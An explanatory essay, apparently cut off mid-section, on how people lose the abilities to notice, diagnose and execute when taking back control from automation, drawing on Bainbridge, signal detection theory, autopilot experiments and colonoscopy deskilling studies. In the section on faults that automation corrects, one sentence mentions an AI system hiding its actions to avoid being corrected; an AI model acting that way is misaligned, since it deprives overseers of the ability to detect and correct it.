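# Noticing, diagnosing and executing: which abilities people lose to automation, and which they need to take back control

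## What are the three abilities, and why separate them?

Automation moves work from people to machines, but someone usually remains responsible for taking it back when the machine fails. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have examined this return to human control since at least the 1970s, at first in power stations, chemical plants and aircraft. Doctors, accountants and programmers who hand part of their work to artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem. A takeover is the whole process of moving from automated to human control. During a takeover, people must notice that they are needed, diagnose what went wrong, and execute the work themselves. A person can lose one of these three abilities and keep the others, as an invented case shows.

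Suppose a software company uses an automated service to review changes to its code. The service checks each change for mistakes and blocks or approves it, and approved changes go into the product. This works well for a year. Then somebody lowers a limit on how much text the service receives, so it checks only the first part of each long change but approves the whole. No alarm sounds, because these approvals look like any others. A failure that triggers no alarm is a silent failure.

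Two weeks later the product breaks twice in three days. The engineer on duty traces both breakdowns to approved changes. She could put this down to bad luck, repair the two faults and go home. Instead she concludes that the service is passing things it ought to catch, and that people will have to step in. That is noticing: recognising that something is wrong and that a person must step in. (Had she only repaired the two faults, she would have seen that something was wrong and still not have noticed, in this sense.)

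She does not yet know the cause. The vendor may have altered the model behind the service, a colleague may have deleted a rule, or the programmers may be writing harder code. She compares the bad changes, sees that all of them are long and that every fault is near the end, and finds the limit. Diagnosing means working out what has gone wrong well enough to choose a response. Here, she needs to know that short changes still get a full check but long ones do not, and that two weeks of long changes already in the product need a second look. She does not need to know who lowered the limit or why.

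People now have to review the long changes. They read the code, work out what it will do with input its author didn't anticipate, ask for missing tests, and try to keep up with a queue that the service used to clear in minutes. Executing means doing by hand the work the system was doing. Repairing the limit is a separate job, and may fall to the vendor.

The engineer could also have stopped the service at any point after she noticed the problem, by withdrawing its permission to approve anything. Stopping means switching the system off or cutting its access. It differs from executing because the work still has to be done, and here forty changes are waiting that nobody has read. She can stop the service before diagnosing the problem, and in this case she probably should, since the code can wait a day.

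*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which later writers on automation still take as their starting point, drew this three-way division for the process industries, where plants run continuously. In such a plant, normal running and shut-down may be automatic while people still handle start-up and abnormal conditions. The designer automates what they can and leaves the rest to the operator, who may end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator monitors whether the automatic system is working correctly (noticing). If it is not, the operator calls a more experienced colleague or takes over. Taking over requires cognitive skills to diagnose the fault (diagnosing) and manual control skills to stabilise the process (executing).

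The division into three abilities fits less well outside the control room. Bainbridge used "manual control" to mean a physical skill, such as bringing a process smoothly to a new level without overshooting. When a programmer reviews code or an accountant closes the books, executing the task is itself thinking. Evidence about manual skills therefore does not automatically apply to this work. Pilots retain their manual skills better than their reasoning, but reviewing code involves no comparable manual skill.

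Bainbridge's remarks on shut-down show why stopping should be treated separately. She would have a plant shut itself down where that is simple and cheap. Her example of a system that cannot just be turned off is an aircraft in flight, which somebody or something must stabilise. She also treats diagnosis as a basis for both shut-down and recovery, so stopping a plant can take more understanding than withdrawing a permission does.

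### How the standard schemes fit

Two widely used schemes divide the same work differently. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. It distinguishes four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can set each class at its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A review service that only highlights suspicious lines automates analysis. One that also approves changes and puts them into the product automates selection and implementation too, so people get less practice.

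The other scheme is older and has more steps. Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, drew on records of people thinking aloud: operators starting up thermal power stations, and technicians looking for faults in electronic equipment. He arranged what they knew at each point into the sequence a novice would have to follow, which became the decision ladder. One leg goes up from detecting a need for action, through observing, to identifying the state of the system and interpreting its consequences. At the top, the person weighs those consequences against goals. The other leg goes down through defining a task and planning a procedure to execution. The engineer would trace the two breakdowns to the lowered limit, work out what it has done to the product, weigh delay against the risk of more breakdowns, decide to review every long change, work out who reads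 what, and start reading. Designers still use the ladder. For example, *Leaps and shunts*, a study of pilot decision aids, applies it to an oil leak in an aircraft engine, using interviews with six airline pilots.

| | Bainbridge | Parasuraman and colleagues | Rasmussen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Monitoring | Information acquisition, in part | Activation (detecting a need for action) |
| Diagnosing | Cognitive skills | Information analysis | Observing, identifying the state, interpreting consequences |
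| Choosing a response | Cognitive skills, undivided | Decision and action selection | Evaluating, defining the task, planning a procedure |
| Executing | Manual control skills | Action implementation | Execution |

The third row, choosing a response, fits awkwardly because it falls between diagnosing and executing, and a person can fail at it while doing well at both. Our engineer may know exactly what the limit has done and still keep the service running at full permission because a customer is waiting for a release. *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), draws on thousands of papers and technical reports and treats decisionmaking as a separate function between understanding and action, with its own causes of failure. It also includes teamwork, which a list of individual abilities leaves out. When one person notices, another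 diagnoses and a whole department executes, each may do well and the takeover may still fail because they communicate badly.

Noticing fits the four classes badly for a different reason. In the example, the engineer has to acquire information about the service, which itself acquires information about code. Parasuraman and colleagues classify the work that people and machines share, but none of their classes covers supervising the machine, which Bainbridge made the operator's first task.

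Skilled people seldom go through every step of the decision ladder. Rasmussen found that they skip steps, and reason consciously and in detail only when they recognise some uncertainty or ambiguity. In the most common shortcut, according to *Revisualizing the Decision Ladder in Terms of Flow* (2026), a familiar pattern triggers a procedure the person has already learned, without deep analysis. *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) compares this with the work of the psychologist Gary Klein, whose group held more than 150 interviews with fire commanders, tank platoon leaders and other experienced decision makers. When these people recognised a type of situation, they usually also knew a typical way to respond, so they diagnosed and chose in a single act of recognition. An engineer who met a truncated input last year may likewise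 go straight to the limit on seeing the first bad change. A test built on familiar failures may therefore barely measure the ability to diagnose, because people can pass it without using that ability.

Some researchers doubt the whole approach. In an exchange with Kaber about levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Bainbridge, who wrote *Ironies of Automation*, and Dorneich (2010) attribute the simple picture of independent units of information, decision and action to "classical" human factors. The abilities also depend on some of the same knowledge. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates the older argument that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for. Somebody who has lost the knowledge needed for diagnosing has therefore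 probably lost some ability to notice as well.

These objections suggest that the three abilities aren't compartments in the head or steps that always come in order, but a takeover still requires all three. Naikar defends the ladder in the same way, arguing that it represents what people must do in a system, regardless of how they do it or who does it. Somebody has to see that the service is failing, somebody has to find out enough about why, and somebody has to read the code, however each of them does it.

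### Four conditions that look alike

We can know which demand went unmet without knowing why. Suppose the company stops letting the service approve changes but still shows reviewers its verdict on each one as advice. A reviewer reads a long change that contains a serious fault and lets it through. Her manager sees only a bad review, which a reviewer in any of four quite different conditions could have produced.

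She may have reviewed code well for ten years but hardly at all since the service arrived. This is skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. If she joined the company after the service arrived, she may have a never-learned skill, one she did not acquire because automation did the work from the start. Or she may be an excellent reviewer who has paid no attention to the product for months and does not know that a colleague has moved the permission check this change relies on. She then lacks situation awareness, a current understanding of what the system is doing and what will happen next. People who no longer know a system's condition, whether they have been watching it or ignoring it, are out of the loop. Finally, she may have both the skill and situation awareness, but stop looking when she sees the service's green tick. This is automation bias, the tendency to miss what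 an automated aid does not flag and to accept its wrong advice.

Different literatures have focused on different abilities. Parasuraman and colleagues asked designers to check situation awareness, complacency and skill degradation separately, along with mental workload. Bainbridge had already reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have. Medical educators now call this problem never-skilling. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, distinguish it from deskilling and add mis-skilling, in which doctors absorb a tool's errors into their own reasoning. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of their review, rightly lists overreliance separately from all of these, because a doctor can defer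 to a machine on a question she could have answered alone.

Published figures often don't show which condition is responsible. According to Rising Researcher Academy's *Half Using AI Is Worse Than Not Using It at All*, a newsletter for medical trainees, the same review mentions that more than a third of advanced medical students failed to spot wrong AI answers in written cases. The figure alone doesn't show whether those students had never learned enough to see the errors or knew enough but deferred to the AI. The newsletter also reports that when researchers showed clinicians AI predictions with a built-in skew, such as too much pneumonia in older patients, the clinicians adopted the errors, even when the AI supplied explanations. This result is more telling because people who had only lost skill would have no particular reason to err in the same direction as the AI.

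Removing the automation helps distinguish some of the conditions. Unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task without the automation, shows whether a skill is missing. OnlineMedEd, a medical education company, reports that a 2026 framework in *Nature Medicine* uses the term "false proficiency" for competence that seems real until the AI is removed. The same test hides automation bias, because the reviewer has no automated output to defer to. It also can't show whether a missing skill decayed or was never learned, so the manager needs the reviewer's work history to tell. A reviewer who is only out of the loop will also fail the test unless someone briefs her first.

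The reviewers need different remedies because they lack different things. One whose skill has decayed needs practice. A refresher course will do little for a colleague who never learned to review; she needs teaching, and then a long run of real changes with comments from somebody who can already do the job. A reviewer who is out of the loop needs current information and time to absorb it, which earlier training can't supply. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. For the reviewer who defers, a sensible first step is to hide the green tick until she has written down her own verdict. This takes almost no effort, but it wouldn't help the other three.

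A manager who guesses wrong will spend money training people who needed a briefing. The same person may also have more than one condition. A reviewer who accepts the service's verdict for two years gets no practice in that time, and by then hiding the tick may no longer be enough.

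## How do people stop noticing that something is wrong?

In the example of the code review service, two weeks passed before anyone noticed that the service needed human intervention. People miss such faults when so little happens that their attention fades, or when they rely on a machine to point out what matters. Sometimes the automation also compensates for a growing fault, so there is little to see until late. In all these cases, people report fewer faults. They may perceive faults less well or have become more reluctant to report them, and these problems call for different remedies.

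### Perceiving a fault and reporting it

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to perceive a problem from their reluctance to report it. Suppose the company tests a reviewer on 200 code changes, 100 of which contain a planted fault. She flags 84 of the faulty changes, which count as hits, and 16 of the clean ones, which count as false alarms.

Every change gives her some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty changes look more suspicious on average, but the impressions overlap, because some sound code is ugly and some faults sit in tidy code. The distance between the two averages is her sensitivity, or how well she can tell faulty code from clean. Her threshold is how suspicious a change must look before she flags it. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, her sensitivity (d′) follows from her hit rate H and her false alarm rate F:

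d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Her d′ is therefore 1 − (−1) = 2.

After a year of working alongside the service, she takes a similar test and catches only 69 of the 100 faults. We can tell what changed from her false alarms.

| | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
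| First test | 84 | 16 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | Midway between the averages |
| Later test, if she perceives faults less well | 69 | 31 | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | Midway between the averages |
| Later test, if she has a stricter threshold | 69 | 7 | 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 | Half a standard deviation higher |

If the reviewer raises 31 false alarms, she has lost some of her ability to tell faulty code from clean code. If she raises only 7, she can still tell them apart as well as before, but she needs stronger evidence before she holds up a change, perhaps because colleagues complained about the last few she stopped. A manager who counted only the missed faults would send her for training in both cases, which would waste her time in the second.

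A strict threshold can be sensible. Half the changes in the test were faulty, but suppose that in ordinary work one in a hundred is, and that she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, whether misses or false alarms. With a d′ of 2, her best threshold is then ln(99)/2, or about 2.3, standard deviations above the midpoint between the averages. At that threshold she flags roughly one fault in ten, but at the midpoint about 19 in 20 of her flags would be false alarms. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the best threshold is lower. But someone who has worked for years with a reliable machine has met few faults, and she may set her threshold by that experience without thinking much about how serious each kind of mistake is.

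### When almost nothing happens

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how attention fades, because radar operators were missing targets on long watches. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. They were already missing more double steps after the first half hour of a two-hour session.

Bainbridge drew on this work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor a plant for rare abnormalities by watching it, so an automatic alarm has to do this. Somebody must then notice when the alarm fails, which is difficult for the same reason, because the alarm almost always works.

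*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews research on how people detect failures in automated systems. In the vigilance studies it covers, stimulants, loud noise and the threat of electric shock all improved detection, which suggests that low arousal is part of the problem. Longer, stronger or more frequent signals also improved detection. More frequent signals might help by keeping people awake, but they also give people a reason to expect a signal, and so to lower their threshold for reporting one.

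The half-hour limit applies to people who are trying to watch continuously, which most people who work with AI don't do. People at the software company do other work and assume that the review service is running properly. The events they need to notice are rare, as they were for Mackworth's volunteers, but there is no reason to expect their attention to fail on the same timetable.

### Leaving it to the aid

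People also miss failures when they have plenty to do. Gawron describes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an engine also needed checking. Participants detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they checked the engine themselves, but less than 40% when they only had to monitor automation that did the checking. Even pilots detected less than 60% with the automation. It seems more likely that participants were attending to the two tasks that weren't automated than that they were bored.

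In another of their experiments, people detected a smaller share of automation failures when the automation was more reliable. They may have raised their threshold for deciding that something was wrong, since failures of a reliable system are rare. They may also have looked less often, which lowers sensitivity. Hit rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems now mark possible polyps on the screen. Doctors can rely on the AI too much by deferring to a wrong suggestion, or by searching less before it has suggested anything. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to a medical journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), uses the term automation bias only for deferring to a wrong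 suggestion. In a neighbouring letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov point to an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when the AI was on. The doctors also mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. If they had only become stricter about what they counted as a polyp, they would have made this mistake less often, so the experiment suggests that the AI changed how they searched.

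How much work an aid leaves to its user may matter more than how good its advice is. Gawron reports an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students handled disturbances on a ship with one of two support systems. One diagnosed the problem automatically, while the other gave the same advice only after the student had entered values from the affected subsystems. Students took more incorrect actions with the fully automatic system. Entering the values presumably made students look at the ship's condition, giving them a chance to notice when something didn't fit.

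### Faults that the automation corrects

Even attentive people can miss a failure that gives them little to notice. In a 1968 study by Vreuls and colleagues, also in Gawron's review, pilots on a simulated final approach missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft off course. When an autopilot stops working, the aircraft flies much as before, at least for a while, so the failure is nearly silent. A caution light reduced the misses.

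Automation can hide a fault even more thoroughly by compensating for it. An autopilot holds a set altitude by countering whatever pushes the aircraft off that altitude, whether that is a gust or ice. If ice makes the aircraft pitch up, the autopilot moves the controls forward, and it moves them further as more ice forms. The altimeter, which pilots would normally check, shows the intended altitude until the controls reach the end of their travel, and then the aircraft stalls. A pilot who switches the autopilot off shortly before that removes the whole correction at once.

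van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested this with 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator. Each pilot met gradual icing and a gradual engine failure, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot, with other flights in between to disguise the pattern. They detected the icing after 70 seconds on average by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The late detections are more striking. On autopilot, eight of the 20 noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two by hand.

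Holding the controls helped pilots notice the problem sooner. The simulator's control column moved with the autopilot's corrections, and the 13 pilots who kept their hands on it during the automated icing flight noticed 23 seconds earlier on average than the seven who let go. Only two of the 13 noticed as late as the stall, compared with six of the seven. In many newer aircraft, the controls stay still while the autopilot works, so pilots would not feel its corrections.

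The engine failure produced no such difference, and pilots took about 20 seconds either way. An engine gauge dropped almost at once. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 pilots noticed the failure from that gauge, perhaps because they had more time to scan the instruments. So compensation matters less when another display shows the fault directly.

Van den Eijkel and colleagues think the two pilots who noticed the ice late while flying by hand had been pushing the controls forward or trimming against the ice without realising it. People can apparently hide a fault from themselves by compensating for it, as an autopilot does.

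This also happens outside aircraft. A program that automatically retries failed requests hides a server's problems until retrying stops working. In both cases, automation hides the problem as a side effect of useful work, unlike an AI system that hides its actions to avoid being corrected.

### Do people notice more when they are in control?

If people overlook what automation handles for them, keeping them in control might be safest, and some early experiments support this. Laurence Young reported in 1969 that people watching somebody else control a display took two to five times as long as the person in control to detect a change in its behaviour.

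Wickens and Kessel made the comparison more carefully in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures* (1977; journal version 1979). Five student pilots used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watched a simulated autopilot that tracked about as accurately as they did. Normally the stick's position mostly set the cursor's speed, but at unpredictable moments a "failure" made it set the acceleration instead, so the cursor became harder to stop. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they hadn't done so within six seconds, the system went back to normal.

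All five participants detected failures faster when they were in control, but they also missed more of them. With no other task to do, they caught on average 48% of the failures when controlling by hand and 69% on autopilot, with false alarm rates of 12% and 14%. Wickens and Kessel call manual detection "only slightly less accurate", based on a measure that combines hits with false alarms.

The individual results show why such a measure is useful. One student caught 77% of failures by hand and 83% on autopilot, but his false alarms rose from 5% to 12%. By the formula above, his d′ was 2.4 by hand and 2.1 on autopilot, so he caught more on autopilot only because he was readier to pull the trigger. Another went from 50% to 83% while his false alarms fell slightly, and he really did tell failures from normal running better when he watched. (Each of these rates rests on just 30 failures, and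 Wickens and Kessel doubted that the assumptions behind d′ held for their data.)

Their explanation for the speed is that people in control can feel a failure through the hand. When the stick's effect changed, the students began to move it differently and sensed that they were doing so. When students steered by hand, they detected failures at a high rate for the first second or so and then at a much lower rate. When they watched the autopilot, they detected failures at a steady rate. The students' adjustments also kept the cursor closer to the target, so anyone who hadn't felt the change early on had less visible error to notice than someone watching an autopilot that did not adjust. The two pilots who unknowingly corrected for ice may have been in the same position.

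In the earlier experiment, the students alternated between controlling and watching, which may have muddled what they learned from each. Kessel and Wickens (1982) separated the two in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*. Eighteen students worked in three groups for two sessions of three days each (details are in an earlier conference version, Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*). One group controlled and then watched, another watched and then controlled, and a third watched throughout. People in control were both faster and more accurate at detecting failures than people watching. On a score that combined speed with accuracy, their advantage was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment.

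The skill transferred only from controlling to watching. Students who had controlled the system for three days were better at detecting failures when they switched to watching than students who began by watching. Students who watched for all six days got no such benefit from their first three. Students who switched from watching to controlling started slightly ahead of beginners, but the lead was not statistically reliable and was gone by the second day.

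Kessel and Wickens's result suggests that people who supervise work they have never done may be worse at noticing when they need to take over, besides lacking the skills to do so, as Bainbridge feared. However, the result comes from a few days of a simple tracking task and doesn't show how long the benefit of doing the work by hand lasts. Reviewing code by hand plausibly teaches people what faulty code looks like, but they can't feel a fault in code as they could through a joystick.

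#### Why landings gave the opposite result

Ephrath and Curry (1977) had already found the reverse. As Gawron describes it, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no view outside, in three levels of wind. They controlled its sideways path, its vertical path, both or neither by hand, and the autopilot handled the rest. They took longer to detect failures in a direction they were controlling, and those were the only failures they missed.

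The kind of failure explains part of the conflict. In a closely related landing experiment, Ephrath pushed the aircraft gradually off its path but did not change how it responded to the controls. As Wickens and Kessel point out, a pilot can correct such a drift without learning a new way of handling the aircraft, so pilots probably felt little through the controls. Ephrath's autopilot also did not adapt to the failure, so someone monitoring the display could still see the deviation.

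Workload is the other usual explanation. William Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling a system helps people detect a failure if it gives them cues to the failure and leaves them enough capacity to use those cues. Otherwise, it only takes attention away from detection. Gawron finds this "eminently plausible", since landing an aircraft takes far more effort than following a target.

The experiments only loosely support the part about workload. When Wickens and Kessel gave their five students a second tracking task, detection got worse in both conditions but was still better when a student was in control. In their conference paper of the same year, with three subjects, the advantage of being in control grew as the load increased. Ephrath and Curry themselves found that detection time did not rise steadily with workload, and concluded that being in control had an effect separate from workload.

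The kind of extra work seems to matter more than the amount. In a later experiment by Wickens and Kessel, mental arithmetic impaired people who were watching an automated system, but a second tracking task did not. The tracking task did impair people who were controlling the system by hand. A supervisor who answers email while watching an automated system might therefore be impaired more than someone who answers email while doing the work by hand, even if both are equally busy.

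It also hasn't been established that controllers were faster because of cues they felt through the joystick. Kessel and Wickens tried to weaken those cues by removing the joystick's resistance, but to their surprise, detection didn't suffer. The position and movement of the hand may have been enough.

### Doctors after the AI goes off

In these experiments people were either in control or watching. Doctors who use AI in colonoscopy are somewhere in between, because they steer the camera themselves and the AI helps only with looking for polyps. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the article to which the two letters respond, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when these doctors have to look without AI again.

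Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. After that, the date determined whether a colonoscopy used AI. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the introduction, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for an average of nearly 28 years. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. A higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers.

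In procedures done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before clinicians began using AI to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI.

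Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite a mammography experiment in which physicians detected less when they expected computer support. This would be a change of habit rather than a loss of skill, and three months seems a short time for nearly three decades of skill to decay. But we can't tell from the adenoma detection rate whether the doctors' perception or their threshold changed, because it measures only the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma, and nobody knows how many adenomas were there to find.

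#### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones (a median of 59 years against 62), which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both age and sex, but they only divided age into two groups, split at 60. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the groups probably remain.

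The patients examined after the AI was introduced may have been at lower risk than those examined before. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. Even with the AI on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues take this comparison as a sign that AI trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the unassisted group may already have got worse. But a shift to lower-risk patients from the waiting lists would produce the same pattern.

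The doctors may also have hurried, since they were doing far more procedures. The data don't include withdrawal times, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, and Zhou notes that this could affect detection considerably. This seems the most serious omission, because a heavier workload could lower the detection rate even if AI had no effect on the doctors.

With only 19 doctors, a few can also shift the average. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's fall could easily be due to chance. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, and the researchers acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall on their own.

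Another objection is that two secondary outcomes, adenomas per colonoscopy and advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, did not fall significantly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first outcome is weak support for their objection, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and the study was too small to measure that drop precisely (p = 0.071). The advanced adenomas are better evidence, because they stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. If the doctors did start missing adenomas, they were probably missing small ones.

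In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

#### What the studies of 2026 add

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial in Norway. Mori is an author of both studies. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

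| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with AI. After they stopped using it, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with Poland, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

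The Norwegian trial counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it would miss a loss confined to smaller ones, where the Polish results suggest the loss occurred. Its doctors also used a different AI system, and some of the inexperienced ones did very few procedures in the last phase (one did 14). Even so, it was prospective and followed the same doctors through all three phases, so it deserves more weight than the Polish comparison, which spanned a disrupted winter. On present evidence, a drop of 6 points looks more like an upper estimate of AI's effect on experienced doctors than a typical one.

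A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance without AI over three years. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly less often when they used AI. They found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate without it. The letter suggests that the AI's markers draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study was observational, so differences between patients could still explain the result, although the letter describes the groups as well matched. If the suggestion is right, doctors are missing dangerous growths while the AI is on, and testing them with it off would never reveal the problem.

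## How do people lose the ability to work out what went wrong?

After the engineer saw that all the bad changes were long, she still had to ask what in the review service could make length matter, and for that she had to know roughly how the service works. She also had to know what else had happened that fortnight, or she might have blamed a new colleague or a rushed release.

People who work alongside automation may not understand how a system works, either because they never learned or because they have forgotten through disuse. They can also lose track of its current state after a single afternoon spent on something else.

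### What people do when they diagnose

For *Theory of Troubleshooting*, Starr and Storey (2026) interviewed 27 professional software developers about tracking down faults. They define troubleshooting as building a mental model of the cause of unexpected behaviour. Vessey, whose earlier work Starr and Storey review, found that experts often began without guessing a cause, although several accounts of debugging describe a loop in which the programmer guesses a cause, tests the guess and revises it. The experts had a picture of how the program ought to behave, saw the fault as a departure from it, and arrived at an explanation as they got to know the code.

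Both ways of working out what went wrong depend on knowing how the system should behave. Without that knowledge, a person can think of few possible causes and has nothing to compare the fault with.

Starr and Storey also describe a study by Böhme and colleagues, in which twelve professional engineers together spent a month on 27 real bugs. The engineers gave essentially the same explanation for each bug, so a diagnosis can mostly be judged right or wrong. They found four of the bugs very difficult and blamed undocumented parts of the code. Starr and Storey think the engineers were struggling to work out what earlier programmers had intended.

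People who ask AI to write code may have the same difficulty with it. In two laboratory studies of the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, also in Starr and Storey's review, developers got started more easily but had more trouble troubleshooting the generated code. Developers have to decide what each part of a function is for when they write it by hand, but if they accept a finished function, they can put that off until it breaks.

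### Knowing the process and knowing its present state

According to Bainbridge, operators form beliefs about how a plant can behave by running it, such as how long the temperature takes to respond to a valve. When something unusual happens, they combine these beliefs to work out a strategy they may never have used before.

She saw two reasons why people who only mind the machine would be bad at this. First, people retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and her example of the opposite is a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. Second, the knowledge develops only when people use it and find out whether it worked. Trainees who hear the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably won't understand much of it, and they will remember little because they have not connected it with the rest of the job. So an experienced operator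 may suffer skill decay, while a successor never learned the skill.

She calls knowledge of the present state "working storage". It consists mainly of conclusions the operator has already drawn from the readings, including predictions and decisions that will be useful later. A reviewer who has followed the product all week might know that the payments team is halfway through moving a permission check, so odd errors there are probably harmless until Thursday. A newcomer can see the errors on a dashboard at once, but still has to work out what they mean.

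Manual operators came in early to build up this picture. An operator who must act at once after hours of letting the automation run has only minimal information to act on. Bainbridge thought that even an up-to-date picture would be useless when a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, and that only a reliable automatic response could deal with such a failure.

A veteran back from holiday may need only half an hour with the logs to work out what went wrong, but someone who never learned how the system works can't tell which entries matter.

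An engineer's knowledge of an AI review service may be out of date even if she uses that knowledge every day, because the vendor can replace the model behind the service overnight. Bainbridge's operators mostly avoided this problem, since a chemical plant behaves much the same from one year to the next.

### Seeing the facts without understanding them

Bainbridge reported no experiment to support her argument. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the part about the present state. They asked people to choose routes for a car with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision.

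They compared five levels of control. At the first, people decided by themselves. At the second, the expert system made suggestions. At the third it acted if the person agreed, at the fourth it acted unless the person objected, and at the fifth it decided and acted alone. After a while the expert system failed, and everybody had to choose routes unaided.

People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. How much control they had held before the failure made a large difference. Full automation produced the worst results, and intermediate levels did less harm. Participants who had used automation knew the basic facts of the situation about as well as people who had chosen by hand. But they were worse at saying what those facts meant for the journey, which suggests more trouble with diagnosing than with noticing.

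Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to weigh the distance against the traffic and remembers the result, while someone watching a program choose can read the same two numbers without relating them. Gawron's review describes a result that fits this explanation: maritime students made fewer mistakes when they had to enter the ship's readings themselves before getting advice.

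The experiment measured how quickly people chose a route, though, not whether they could find a fault, and a slow decision may still be a good one. The experiment is good evidence that people who let a system decide have to catch up afterwards, but weaker evidence about how well they would then diagnose a fault.

People can also have a clear but wrong picture of what the system is doing. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list detecting a failure and understanding the state of the system as separate difficulties. Their examples include the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, which is far shallower. If so, they believed they knew what the aircraft was doing and had no reason to check.

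### Learning to program with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) directly tests, among programmers, Bainbridge's claim that people acquire long-term knowledge by working with a system and seeing what happens. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library for the programming language Python that helps a program do several things at once. All of them used Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior in its summary of the experiment, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding.

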